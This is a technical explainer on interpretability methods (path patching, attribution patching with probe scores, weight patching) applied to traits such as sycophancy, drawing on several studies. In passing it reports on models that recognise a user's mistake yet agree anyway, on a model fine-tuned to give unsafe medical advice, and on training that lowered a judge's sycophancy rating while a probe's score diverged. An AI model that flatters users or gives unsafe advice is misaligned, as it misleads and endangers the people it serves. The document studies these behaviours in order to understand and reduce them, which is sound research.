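Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. They took their source activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. They worked backwards, first patching the route from each head to the output, which showed that three late heads strongly supported the right name. They then patched the routes from earlier heads to these three heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found four heads that signal the position of the repeated name.

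Wang and colleagues also found two heads that reduced the model's preference for the right answer. These heads attended to names in the same way as the supporting heads but wrote in the opposite direction, so patching them increased the model's preference for the right name. The team speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

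Papers differ in which routes they count as direct. Wang and colleagues held the other attention heads fixed but let MLPs respond, so their direct effects include effects that pass through an MLP. Head A's direct effect on the toy score is 3 by their definition, because A acts through N, which is an MLP neuron, but 0 by the definition used for the projection map.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Testing every pair of heads this way takes a lot of compute, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about half a million pairs in which one head comes before the other, so researchers usually narrow the candidates with ordinary patching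 first.

### Choosing the metric

Most patching studies measure a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. On the Mary-and-John task, the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Makelov and colleagues note that the average difference of about 3.5 in GPT-2 Small makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. They prefer this metric to counting how many answers flip, because large changes can leave that count the same. For example, a swap that reduces the difference from 3.5 to 0.1 removes nearly all of the preference without flipping the answer.

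Probabilities have a different weakness in that they barely change when a swap makes an unlikely answer even less likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the destination run. A swap that raises its logit by 2 relative to the alternatives increases the probability to 6.9%, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. A swap that lowers the logit by 2 reduces it to 0.14%, a loss of less than one point. Both swaps change the logit by the same amount, but the second is easy to miss. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) similarly argues that measuring probability can miss components that work against the answer.

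The same paper shows that the metric can change where a behaviour appears to be located. It patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, while the model recalled facts. The effects were much more concentrated at the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability than by logit difference. When the prompt was corrupted by replacing tokens, the paper's ratio for this concentration was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When it was corrupted by adding random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

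A logit difference requires an answer that begins with one of two known tokens. This works for sycophancy when the user asks "Am I correct?", but no single token expresses an emotional tone. One can compute the probe score at any token of an open-ended reply. However, it only measures movement along w at one layer, and a swap may raise it without changing how the model behaves.

A judge can measure the behaviour itself by rating the generated text, but this requires a new response for every swap, and the ratings can reflect incoherence as well as the trait. The two runs also stop matching once the model starts to write. If a swap changes the third word of the reply, the saved activations for the fourth word come from a different sentence. One compromise is to rank components with a probe score while both runs read the same fixed reply, then swap the top few at the prompt tokens only and have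 a judge rate what the model writes.

### Does a probe respond to the same components as the model?

This compromise depends on the probe and the behaviour responding to the same components. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *SCIURus*, where the trait was whether a model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the proportion that were correct. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

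They then removed the information about the question's subject by setting its embeddings to zero, and restored one location at a time from the normal run. At each location they recorded how far the probe and the probability of the right answer recovered. If both depend on the same parts of the network, a restoration that brings the probe halfway back to normal should also bring the probability halfway back. Across 100 factual questions, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases.

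Teplica and colleagues label this experiment "path patching" in a diagram, but they restored whole layer outputs and MLP states at particular tokens. The results therefore show that the probe and the answer depend on similar places in the network, but do not isolate routes between components. Two different heads in the same layer would look like one shared location.

The effects on the probe and the answer also differed in some consistent ways. Restorations generally moved the probe more than the answer, and attention heads in different layers often carried the two kinds of information to the last token. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the probe more confident but reduced the probability of the correct answer, "Google", below its value in the corrupted run. The team suggests that heads like the opposing ones in the Mary-and-John circuit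 may be suppressing a word that already appears in the question.

The match was looser when they removed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. The change in the probe explained a median of 33% of the variance in accuracy, although it predicted accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. They also removed random sets of layers and used regression to estimate each layer's effect on the probe and on accuracy. The two sets of estimates correlated more than chance would predict in all but one case.

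So a probe score can be a useful first filter, at least when the probe tracks the behaviour this closely. Teplica and colleagues trained their probe to predict the model's own success. A trait vector built from two sets of prompts isn't trained to predict what the model eventually does, so its ranking of components needs more checking against behaviour.

### Heads that work against sycophancy

A head that responds strongly to the contrast that defines a trait may actually suppress the trait. The clearest example comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a single-author preprint that examines whether sycophantic models fail to detect a user's mistake or detect it and agree regardless.

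Pandey compared two tasks in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, the user gives their answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the "factual lying" task, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. Each task has 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt has a right answer and the other has a wrong answer. The two tasks use different trivia questions.

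**Ranking the heads.** For each head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last prompt token changed when the answer was wrong instead of right:

write-norm of head i = length of (mean r_i over wrong answers − mean r_i over right answers) W_O[i]

The write-norm is almost the same as an entry in the projection map, but it takes the length of the change instead of its dot product with w. In the toy model, head A has a write-norm of 2 and head B has 0.5. The write-norm can therefore find a head like A, which supplies the cue without writing the trait. But A would get the same score if no later component used the cue. The write-norm also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a head supports or opposes a trait.

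In a model with N heads, Pandey took about √N heads with the highest write-norms for each task and counted how many appeared in both lists. Chance alone would give about one shared head. The median shared fraction was 67%, with a range from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, where 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Shuffling heads within their layers showed that the overlap was not simply due to the same layers being active in both tasks.

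Both contrasts compare right answers with wrong ones, so a head that detects errors should score highly in both, and the overlap should be large. Pandey's control experiments support this. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 out of 15 for another task that required judging correctness, but fell to 5 without that requirement. The ranking therefore identifies heads that respond to the user being wrong, and does not compare sycophantic replies with honest ones.

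Pandey also used path patching to measure the effects of routes between heads and from heads to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects for sycophancy and factual lying had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 routes. When Pandey added a third task, in which the prompt tells the model to lie, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 across 216 routes. In Phi-4, the three correlations were between 0.988 and 0.995.

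These correlations are stronger evidence of shared computation than the overlap in rankings, because they compare causal effects. They still partly reflect the similarity between the tasks. Correlation also ignores the overall size of the effects, so a route could matter much more for one task than for another and the correlation could still be high.

When Pandey used opinion questions, many of the same heads scored highly in the five models tested, but the direction for agreement was nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness. A head can produce different outputs on different prompts, so the same heads can score highly on two tasks without having the same function in both.

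Setting the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. If these heads produced sycophancy, removing them would have been expected to lower it. Accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so the model could still judge statements about as well as before. The heads seem to carry the information that the user is wrong, which helps the model disagree.

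Zeroing the shared heads had different effects in other models. The table shows the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing, with positive numbers meaning more agreement. The control heads are random heads with output matrices of the same size.

| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Effect of shared heads | Effect of control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
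| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Zeroing the heads in Qwen3-8B made the model less sycophantic, lowering its rate of agreement by 61 percentage points. The same ranking therefore selected heads that opposed sycophancy in most of these models but supported it in Qwen3-8B. The effect in Mistral-7B was only slightly larger than the control. At 70 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect.

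Pandey's sycophancy vector has a similar problem with its sign. It points from prompts where the user is right to prompts where the user is wrong. In Gemma, it promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", while the opposite direction promotes "yes" and "agreed". Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream of Gemma-2-27B raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%. So a vector named after a trait can represent a signal that suppresses the trait.

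Another test removed every attention head, then restored the highest-ranked shared heads. Restoring two heads was enough to bring Gemma-2-2B back to its usual rate of sycophancy, which Pandey takes as evidence that the heads are sufficient. But a model with only two working heads can barely move information between tokens, so it may say "yes" for reasons that have little to do with how the full model decides. In the full model, the shared heads have the opposite effect.

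Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. The overlap between tasks fell only slightly, from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads, while the effect of removing the direction grew from 10.5 to 27 percentage points. Pandey also trained two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, to disagree with mistaken users. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on the sycophancy task still detected false statements about as well as before. These results fit the idea that training can change how a model uses its error signal without removing it.

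Pandey describes per-head patching as reproducing the write-norm ranking, but the two measures agreed only moderately. In the three models where Pandey patched every head, the correlation between a head's write-norm and its patching effect was between 0.41 and 0.61. The overlap between tasks was also less consistent when heads were ranked by patching. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama overlap is more than the 0.2 heads expected by chance, but much less than the 21 of 32 found by write-norm. The Llama patching result used 150 prompt pairs, compared with 30 for the other two models.

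The moderate correlation makes write-norm a reasonable way to choose which heads to patch in a large model, but it is too weak for write-norm to replace patching. Finding out whether a head strengthens or weakens the trait requires changing the head's output and observing the behaviour.

### Swapping between two models

The source and destination runs can also come from different models. This helps when fine-tuning, rather than the prompt, has introduced a trait. Both runs can use the same text, so their token positions match.

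In an exploratory experiment posted on an online forum, a researcher copied activations from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The researcher searched 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons, and kept those that moved multiple-choice answers towards safe advice without shifting scores on science questions too far. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP blocks.

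An AI judge then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version of the model wrote them. It rated 27 of the patched model's answers as safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the original. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same kind of fine-tuning, swapping 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama model. The Llama search had almost no effect until the researcher relaxed one of its settings.

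The samples are small and each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The experiment suggests that healthy activations in 17 heads are nearly enough to restore safe advice. The researcher did not copy the fine-tuned heads' activations into the original model, so it is unknown whether they would be enough to produce bad advice.

In the same experiment, most written answers stayed safe even though the multiple-choice metric suggested that the bad behaviour was fully installed. The researcher added the average difference between the two models' activations to the original Qwen model, which reduced its preference for safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2. Of 15 written answers, 9 were still safe and only two were clearly unsafe. By comparison, 14 were safe before the change and 12 were safe after adding a random direction of the same size.

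The 17 heads also did not appear to be where fine-tuning had changed the weights most. Across units, the size of the weight changes had a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.17) with how much swapping the unit's activation changed the behaviour. One possible reason is that the heads carry information produced by earlier components. Copying a head's activation from the original model also copies the effects of everything that fed into it.

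In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the components that are the source of a behaviour from those that carry it. They copy a component's weights, rather than its activation, from a fine-tuned model into the base model and keep the input the same. The component then operates on the base model's residual stream, so any effect must come from its own altered weights.

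Suppose that in the toy model, the base model's head A does not write the cue, but fine-tuning changes A's weights so that it does. Neuron N has the same weights in both models. Copying N's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model raises the score by 3, which makes N look like part of what changed. Copying N's weights has no effect because they were already the same. Copying A's weights raises the score by 3 because the base model's N then responds to the cue.

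Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction-following, such as obeying a request to write only in capital letters. They measured how closely the residual stream matched a vector for the instruction, which is similar to a probe score. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching selected more neurons in the early layers. Because testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours, they screened neurons with a gradient estimate.

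They then tested the two groups on the capital-letters task. Removing a few middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had a large effect in both tests. Tracing backwards from the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching led to many of the same neurons, with an average overlap of about 35% in the 3-billion-parameter model and similar overlap in the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models. This supports the idea that the early neurons supply a signal that the heads gather and pass on.

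However, Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of a head, because several heads may share the same key and value weights. The swaps could therefore understate a head's role as a source if its key or value weights had changed. Swapping one component at a time can also miss changes that work only in combination, and the early neurons did show such a collective effect.

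Weight patching would show, for example, which components fine-tuning changed to make a model more sycophantic. It would miss a component that both models already had, even if the trait depended on it, as the trait does on neuron N in the toy model. It also needs a suitable pair of models, and Sun and colleagues tested it on instructions rather than character traits.

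## Attribution patching with a probe score as the metric

Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every component, which is practical for a thousand heads but not for several hundred thousand neurons. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the results of these runs. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find components worth patching exactly. It works for any metric that is differentiable with respect to the model's activations, including a probe score.

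### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Suppose a component's activation is a_source in the source run and a_destination in the destination run. If the two are close together, the metric changes roughly in a straight line from one to the other, so its slope is enough to predict the result of a swap. The slope is the gradient, a list with one number for each coordinate of the activation. Each number is the rate at which the metric changes as that coordinate changes. The estimate is then

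estimated effect = (a_source − a_destination) · g

where g is the gradient of the metric in the destination run. For example, if a head's activation had only two coordinates and the swap moved it from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.5, 0.4), the change would be (0.3, −0.6). With a gradient of (2, −1), the estimated effect is 0.3 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.2.

A component scores highly only if its activation differs between the two runs and the metric is sensitive to that difference. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting the verb. The gradient for these neurons is close to zero, so they get low scores. Pandey's write-norm measures only how much a head's output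 changes, not whether that change affects the metric.

The estimate is less accurate when the metric is nonlinear between the two activations. Nanda found that it works decently for small pieces such as head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a closer match with gradients taken midway between the two runs.

### One backward pass for every component

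In training, backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the layers to compute how the loss depends on every weight. Along the way, it also computes how the loss depends on every activation. Attribution patching uses these activation gradients, but starts from the metric instead of the loss. A single backward pass then gives the metric's gradient for every head and neuron at every token.

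The whole procedure therefore takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 neurons, which gives the following costs for one contrast pair:

| Components tested separately | Runs for exact patching | Cost of attribution patching, in forward passes |
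|---|---|---|
| 1,024 heads | 1,024 | about 4 |
| 458,752 neurons | 458,752 | about 4 |
| 1,024 heads at each of 100 tokens | 102,400 | about 4 |
| 458,752 neurons at each of 100 tokens | about 46 million | about 4 |

The same three passes provide the scores for all four rows. At 50 runs per second, patching every neuron exactly would take about two and a half hours for one contrast pair and three weeks for 200 pairs. Attribution patching's main extra requirement is memory, because the backward pass uses the activations from the forward pass.

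Nanda gives a similar estimate for GPT-2 XL, where scoring every head at each of 100 tokens is about 30,000 times faster with attribution patching than with activation patching. He acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first, then test individual heads only in the layers that matter. This saves many runs, but it can miss a layer in which one head strengthens the trait and another weakens it.

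Gradients also make it possible to estimate path patching with little compute. The estimated effect that passes directly from an early head into a later one is the dot product of the change in the early head's output and the gradient at the later head's input. The saved activations and gradients are enough to compute this for all roughly half a million pairs of heads in a model of this size.

### The algorithm for a trait

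With a probe score as the metric, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a trait vector w, a layer L and the tokens at which to read the score. The metric is S = w · h_L, averaged over those tokens, where h_L is the residual stream after layer L.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and save every head's r_i and every neuron's activation a_j.
3. Run the model on the destination prompt, save the same activations and compute S.
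4. Backpropagate from S to get its gradient with respect to each r_i and a_j.
5. Score each head as (r_i source − r_i destination) · ∂S/∂r_i, and each neuron as (a_j source − a_j destination) × ∂S/∂a_j. Add up the scores over tokens.
6. Average the scores over many contrast pairs, keeping their signs.
7. Patch the components with the largest positive and negative scores exactly.

**Choosing the layer.** Components after layer L always score zero, because S does not depend on them. A later L therefore includes more components, but many of them may only preserve or adjust a signal that earlier ones created. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the layer where the average score of examples containing the concept rises most steeply, as long as the probe's accuracy there is close to its best. It argues against simply choosing the layer where the probe is most accurate, because the residual stream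 can carry a concept long after the model has computed it. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, its method selected layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

This rule can fail when the probe is weak at every layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it selected layer 1 for truthfulness, where the probe was right only 55% of the time. The probe barely distinguishes true statements from false ones there, so tracing its score is of little use.

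The zero scores after layer L also depend on the text staying fixed. When a model writes its own reply, a component in the last layer can influence the next word, which every layer then processes. A head after layer L could therefore help keep a cheerful tone going and still score zero.

**Matching the tokens.** The subtraction in step 5 requires activations from matching tokens. Han and colleagues discarded pairs of prompts with different numbers of tokens. For a trait, both runs can use the same reply after different system prompts, with scores computed only at the reply tokens. This leaves out what the model computes at the system prompt tokens, unless the two system prompts also line up token by token.

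Attribution scores for heads are convenient to compute at r_i, just before W_O, as in exact patching. Scoring a head's full-width output would give the same number. For neurons, the equivalent place is the input to W_down, the MLP's down-projection, after any gating.

**Averaging.** A head that raises the probe score on half of the pairs and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero, but averaging absolute values makes it look important. Signs also matter because some heads oppose the trait, as Pandey's shared heads did in most models. Han and colleagues summed signed scores over all examples and kept only neurons with positive totals. This is suitable for finding neurons that support a task, but it would leave out any that work against it.

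Exact patching of the top-ranked components can rule out those that the estimate wrongly ranked highly, but it won't find important components that the estimate missed, so Nanda considers missed components the more serious error. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), attribution and exact patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B and 91% of their top 150, but the correlation between their rankings of all heads was only 0.60. The top of the list was therefore much more reliable than the order of the rest, at least with the probability of a correct answer as the metric.

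Han and colleagues applied the neuron version to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and swapped those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks belonged to the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% when they did not. This supports the ranking method by confirming that highly ranked neurons affect performance. However, the metric was a logit difference, so the result doesn't show that a probe score is a good metric.

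### How the gradient contains the projection map

The residual stream at layer L is a sum that includes the component's own output, so part of the gradient of S is simply w. The rest comes from later components that read the output and change their own outputs in response. Let Δo stand for the change in a component's full-width output at a token where we read the score. For a single token, the attribution score is

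score = w · Δo + Σ w · Δu_k

where the sum runs over all later components up to layer L, and Δu_k is the gradient's estimate of how much component k's output would change.

The direct part, w · Δo, is the component's entry in the projection map for the same two runs, calculated as source minus destination instead of trait minus neutral. The indirect part is the sum of the estimated changes in the later components' entries. A head that supplies a cue without writing the trait, like head A in the toy model, has a direct part of zero, so its whole score comes from the indirect part.

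Subtracting the map from the attribution scores therefore separates the heads that write the trait from those that supply the input. A large direct part and a small indirect part suggest that a head writes the trait. If the two parts have opposite signs, later components may be cancelling some of what the head writes. The direct part is exact because the probe score is a plain dot product, so all the approximation error is in the indirect part.

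The MLP in layer L has no later components to influence, so its attribution scores are the same as its map entries. The two methods can differ most in the early layers, where many later components can respond. They also differ at the prompt tokens. When we read the score in the reply, a head's output at a prompt token can affect it only indirectly, through later heads that carry its information forward.

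Attribution scores from different layers, like the effects from exact patching, can include the same path twice, so they don't add up to the total change in the probe score. But within a single layer, the heads' scores add up to the score for the whole attention output.

### From a feature direction back to attention heads

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used this kind of metric on models that answer questions about images, to find heads that drive directions for spatial relations such as "above" and "in front of". They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a small number of learned directions, called features. They kept features that had changed when a language model learned to handle images, then selected those that were active more often for questions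 about space.

The metric was the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's direction, summed over the text tokens after the image. A sparse autoencoder's own measure of feature activity is zero whenever the feature falls below a cutoff, and there may then be no gradient to trace. The dot product avoids this problem, which is also a good reason to use it for traits instead of a probe's yes-or-no prediction.

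Batra and colleagues used the same question in the source and destination runs. One run had the real image, and in the other they replaced the embedding of every image token with an average over 256 other examples. The tokens in the two runs therefore lined up. One could adapt this to traits by replacing only the embeddings of the system prompt words that describe the trait.

They calculated each head's score twice, once with the gradient from the run with the real image and once with the gradient from the other run. They then averaged over the examples that activated the feature most strongly, usually 100 of them. Scores were highest in the middle layers and concentrated in a small number of heads. Batra and colleagues describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two calculations, but their three examples show only partial agreement:

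| Feature | Layer L | Top three heads, real-image gradient | Top three heads, averaged-image gradient | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in front of" | 15 | L13H1, L12H12, L13H18 | L13H18, L5H17, L13H1 | 2 |
| "at the back of" | 20 | L12H12, L13H18, L13H1 | L13H1, L13H18, L14H31 | 2 |
| "above" | 7 | L5H17, L6H5, L0H31 | L5H17, L2H5, L2H6 | 1 |

L13H1 means head 1 in layer 13. Two heads appear for both "in front of" and "at the back of", so they may handle spatial relations more generally. They could not have appeared for "above", because its layer comes before theirs.

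Batra and colleagues checked the ranking by looking at where the heads attended. For questions about things on top of other things, L13H1 focused on the relevant parts of the image, while the lowest-ranked heads did not. L13H1 showed no such focus for unrelated questions. This makes the ranking plausible, but where a head attends doesn't show that it affects the feature. They report no exact patching of the heads. They also took the absolute value of each token's score before averaging, so the ranking doesn't distinguish heads that strengthen a feature from heads that weaken it.

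The evidence that the directions themselves matter is much stronger. Removing the direction for "above" from every layer of the Llama-based model lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general image questions. Removing random features from PaliGemma 2, another of the models, changed spatial accuracy by only about half a point on average. These results give us good reason to investigate what produces the directions, but the listed heads still need to be tested.

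### Tracing a probe score through sparse features

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* calls its method Concept-Targeted Attribution. The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a small number of active features. It then traces the probe score back through these features to produce a graph in which each link shows how much one feature contributes to another.

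This method explains the score for a single prompt, whereas attribution patching compares two runs. It also holds attention patterns and layer-normalisation scales fixed while tracing, so if a feature raises the probe score by changing where a later head attends, the method leaves that effect out. Attribution patching includes such effects, at least approximately, because its gradient passes through the attention pattern. The transcoder version also ranks learned features instead of the model's own neurons, so its results depend on how accurately the transcoder reproduces the MLPs.

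The study's most useful experiment tests whether the same features produce the probe score and the model's output. For each of 50 prompts per concept, the researchers built one graph for the probe score and another for the logit of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table shows the probe score in Gemma-2-2B after each removal. The percentage in brackets is how often the model's most likely next token changed.

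| Concept | Normal score | Without probe-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the probe score by 60% without changing any next tokens. Removing about 350 token-only features changed every next token but left the score almost the same. The probe score and the next token seem to depend on largely separate features.

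The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features reduced the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Removing the shared features nearly eliminated the score and changed two thirds of the next tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the separation held for toxicity, but the truthfulness probe was too weak to test it properly.

These results cast doubt on ranking heads by a probe score alone, though they fall well short of showing that a trait's probe score is unrelated to behaviour. The toxicity prompts contain toxic text, so the probe measures whether the model recognises toxicity, not whether it tends to write it. The next token is also a very narrow measure of output, since removing the features could leave it unchanged and still alter the tone of the following paragraph. Even so, a component can contribute a lot to a probe score without affecting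 what the model does next.

### When the probe score and the behaviour disagree

The main objection to the method is that it explains whatever the probe measures, which may not be the trait. Attribution can sometimes reveal this problem. In the same study, the most informative feature for the sentiment probe was present for 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews. The researchers conclude that it detects the style of a film review, but they also describe it as responding to expletives and slurs in the toxicity experiment, so the labels are uncertain. In either case, it would be a mistake to call it a source of positive sentiment.

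A small student experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions in which the user had already suggested the wrong answer. The model lost reward when a judge model rated its reply as sycophantic. In two training runs, the judge's average rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but the replies' average score on a sycophancy vector at layer 20 rose slightly. Both increases were statistically significant, though only about a tenth of the score's usual standard deviation.

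The vector's score rose by almost the same amount when the original model read the trained model's replies. The trained model was therefore writing text that the judge rated as less sycophantic but the vector scored as more sycophantic. When the student also penalised the vector's score during training, the score fell by more than one standard deviation, while the judge's rating hardly changed. Attribution from this vector could have correctly identified the heads that raised the score without revealing much about which heads made the replies sycophantic.

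A trait can also change through a direction that the chosen vector doesn't cover. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steered two chat models towards personas that doubt or scrutinise, using vectors made without any sycophancy data. This reduced sycophancy, although the persona vectors were largely independent of the usual sycophancy direction. Unlike steering with that direction, it also preserved accuracy when the user was right. Heads that write the sceptical direction could therefore reduce sycophancy but score near zero when the metric uses the usual sycophancy vector. Steering towards agreeable personas didn't produce a matching increase in sycophancy, so scepticism and sycophancy aren't simply opposite ends of one scale.

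Reading a concept well doesn't guarantee that one can change the behaviour either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in a hazard-detection task, but its interpretability methods could not correct the model's errors. One intervention added the mean difference in activations between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed.

### Checking the ranking against behaviour

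The usual reply to this objection is to test the vector by steering with it before tracing its score. If adding w makes the model's replies more sycophantic but still coherent, the direction can at least influence the behaviour. A vector that fails this test is a poor starting point for finding the components that compute the trait.

A steering test alone is not enough to validate the probe score. In the student experiment, steering with the vector raised the judge's sycophancy rating from 4 to 90 out of 100, yet the vector's score later moved in the opposite direction from the judge's rating. A model can respond to a large push along a direction even if its ordinary replies differ for other reasons. A useful second check is whether the probe score also tracks judged behaviour across replies the model writes without steering.

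Removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studied how a language model chooses between options associated with pain and pleasure. Steering the attention output in layer 14 had a strong effect, but removing the pain-pleasure direction from that output did not change the model's preference between two options. Other layers may have supplied the same information. The reported effects of individual heads were also all either zero or 0.063 (1/16, rounded), so the calculation may have been too coarse to detect smaller effects.

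Another check is to repeat the attribution with an output metric. This requires only one more backward pass if the two forward passes run to the final layer. For sycophancy, the metric could be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" after the user asks whether they are correct. For a trait such as cheerfulness, one could write a cheerful and a neutral reply to the same question and use the difference between the average log-probabilities the model assigns to their words. This metric doesn't rely on a single word, but it requires a separate run for each reply.

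Comparing the two rankings helps interpret each one. A head that scores highly only on the probe metric may contribute to a signal that the model hardly uses in these replies. One that scores highly only on the output metric may act after layer L or through a different direction. Heads that score highly on both are the best candidates for exact patching.

An output metric can be misleading too, as the multiple-choice scores were in the medical-advice experiment. Judges can also mistake damage for improvement. Batra and colleagues found that removing some candidate safety features made the model produce incoherent text rather than refuse, so they had to filter these cases out. A final test on full replies therefore needs separate ratings for the trait and for coherence.

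## How far the gradient estimate can be trusted

Attribution patching assumes that the probe score changes linearly as a component's activation moves from its value in one run to its value in the other. In the toy model, even a single neuron violates this assumption.

On the trait run, x1 is 2 and neuron N is active, so each unit of cue adds 3 to the probe score. Swapping in head A's neutral output removes 2 units of cue, so the gradient estimate of the change is −2 × 3 = −6. The actual change is −3, because N switches off once x1 falls to 1 and removing the rest of the cue has no further effect. On the neutral run, x1 is 0 and N is off, so the gradient is zero and head A's estimated effect is 0, but swapping in its trait output raises the score by 3.

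| Component swapped | Trait run: exact | Trait run: estimate | Neutral run: exact | Neutral run: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −3 | −6 | +3 | 0 |
| Head B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Neuron N, after its activation function | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Neuron N, before its activation function | −3 | −6 | +3 | 0 |

The last two rows show why it is better to score neurons after the activation function. The score changes linearly with N's activation, but not with the input to N's activation function.

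Integrated gradients, an older method for explaining neural networks, averages the gradient along the whole path between the two activations. As head A's output moves from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the slope is 3 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in the output, −2, gives the correct answer, −3.

In practice, one averages the gradient over several points, such as ten. Doing this separately for 1,024 heads takes 10,240 forward and backward passes, whereas exact patching takes only 1,024 forward passes. Moving all the components along their paths together reduces the total to ten forward and backward passes, but the scores then include interactions between components that swapping a single component would not involve.

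### Poor estimates, good circuits

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports large errors in an early test of the method on edges, the connections between pairs of components. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the gradient estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact scores (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. For the outliers the paper examines, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, much as head A's does once N switches off.

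The estimates still produced good circuits. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges and compared them with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, these edges matched the known circuits better than those found by ACDC, an automated search based on exact patching.

To find a circuit, the estimates only have to separate important edges from unimportant ones, even if their sizes are wrong. On the Mary-and-John task, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. Running ACDC on the edges left after the gradient screen improved the results further, at least on the documentation task. However, Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard.

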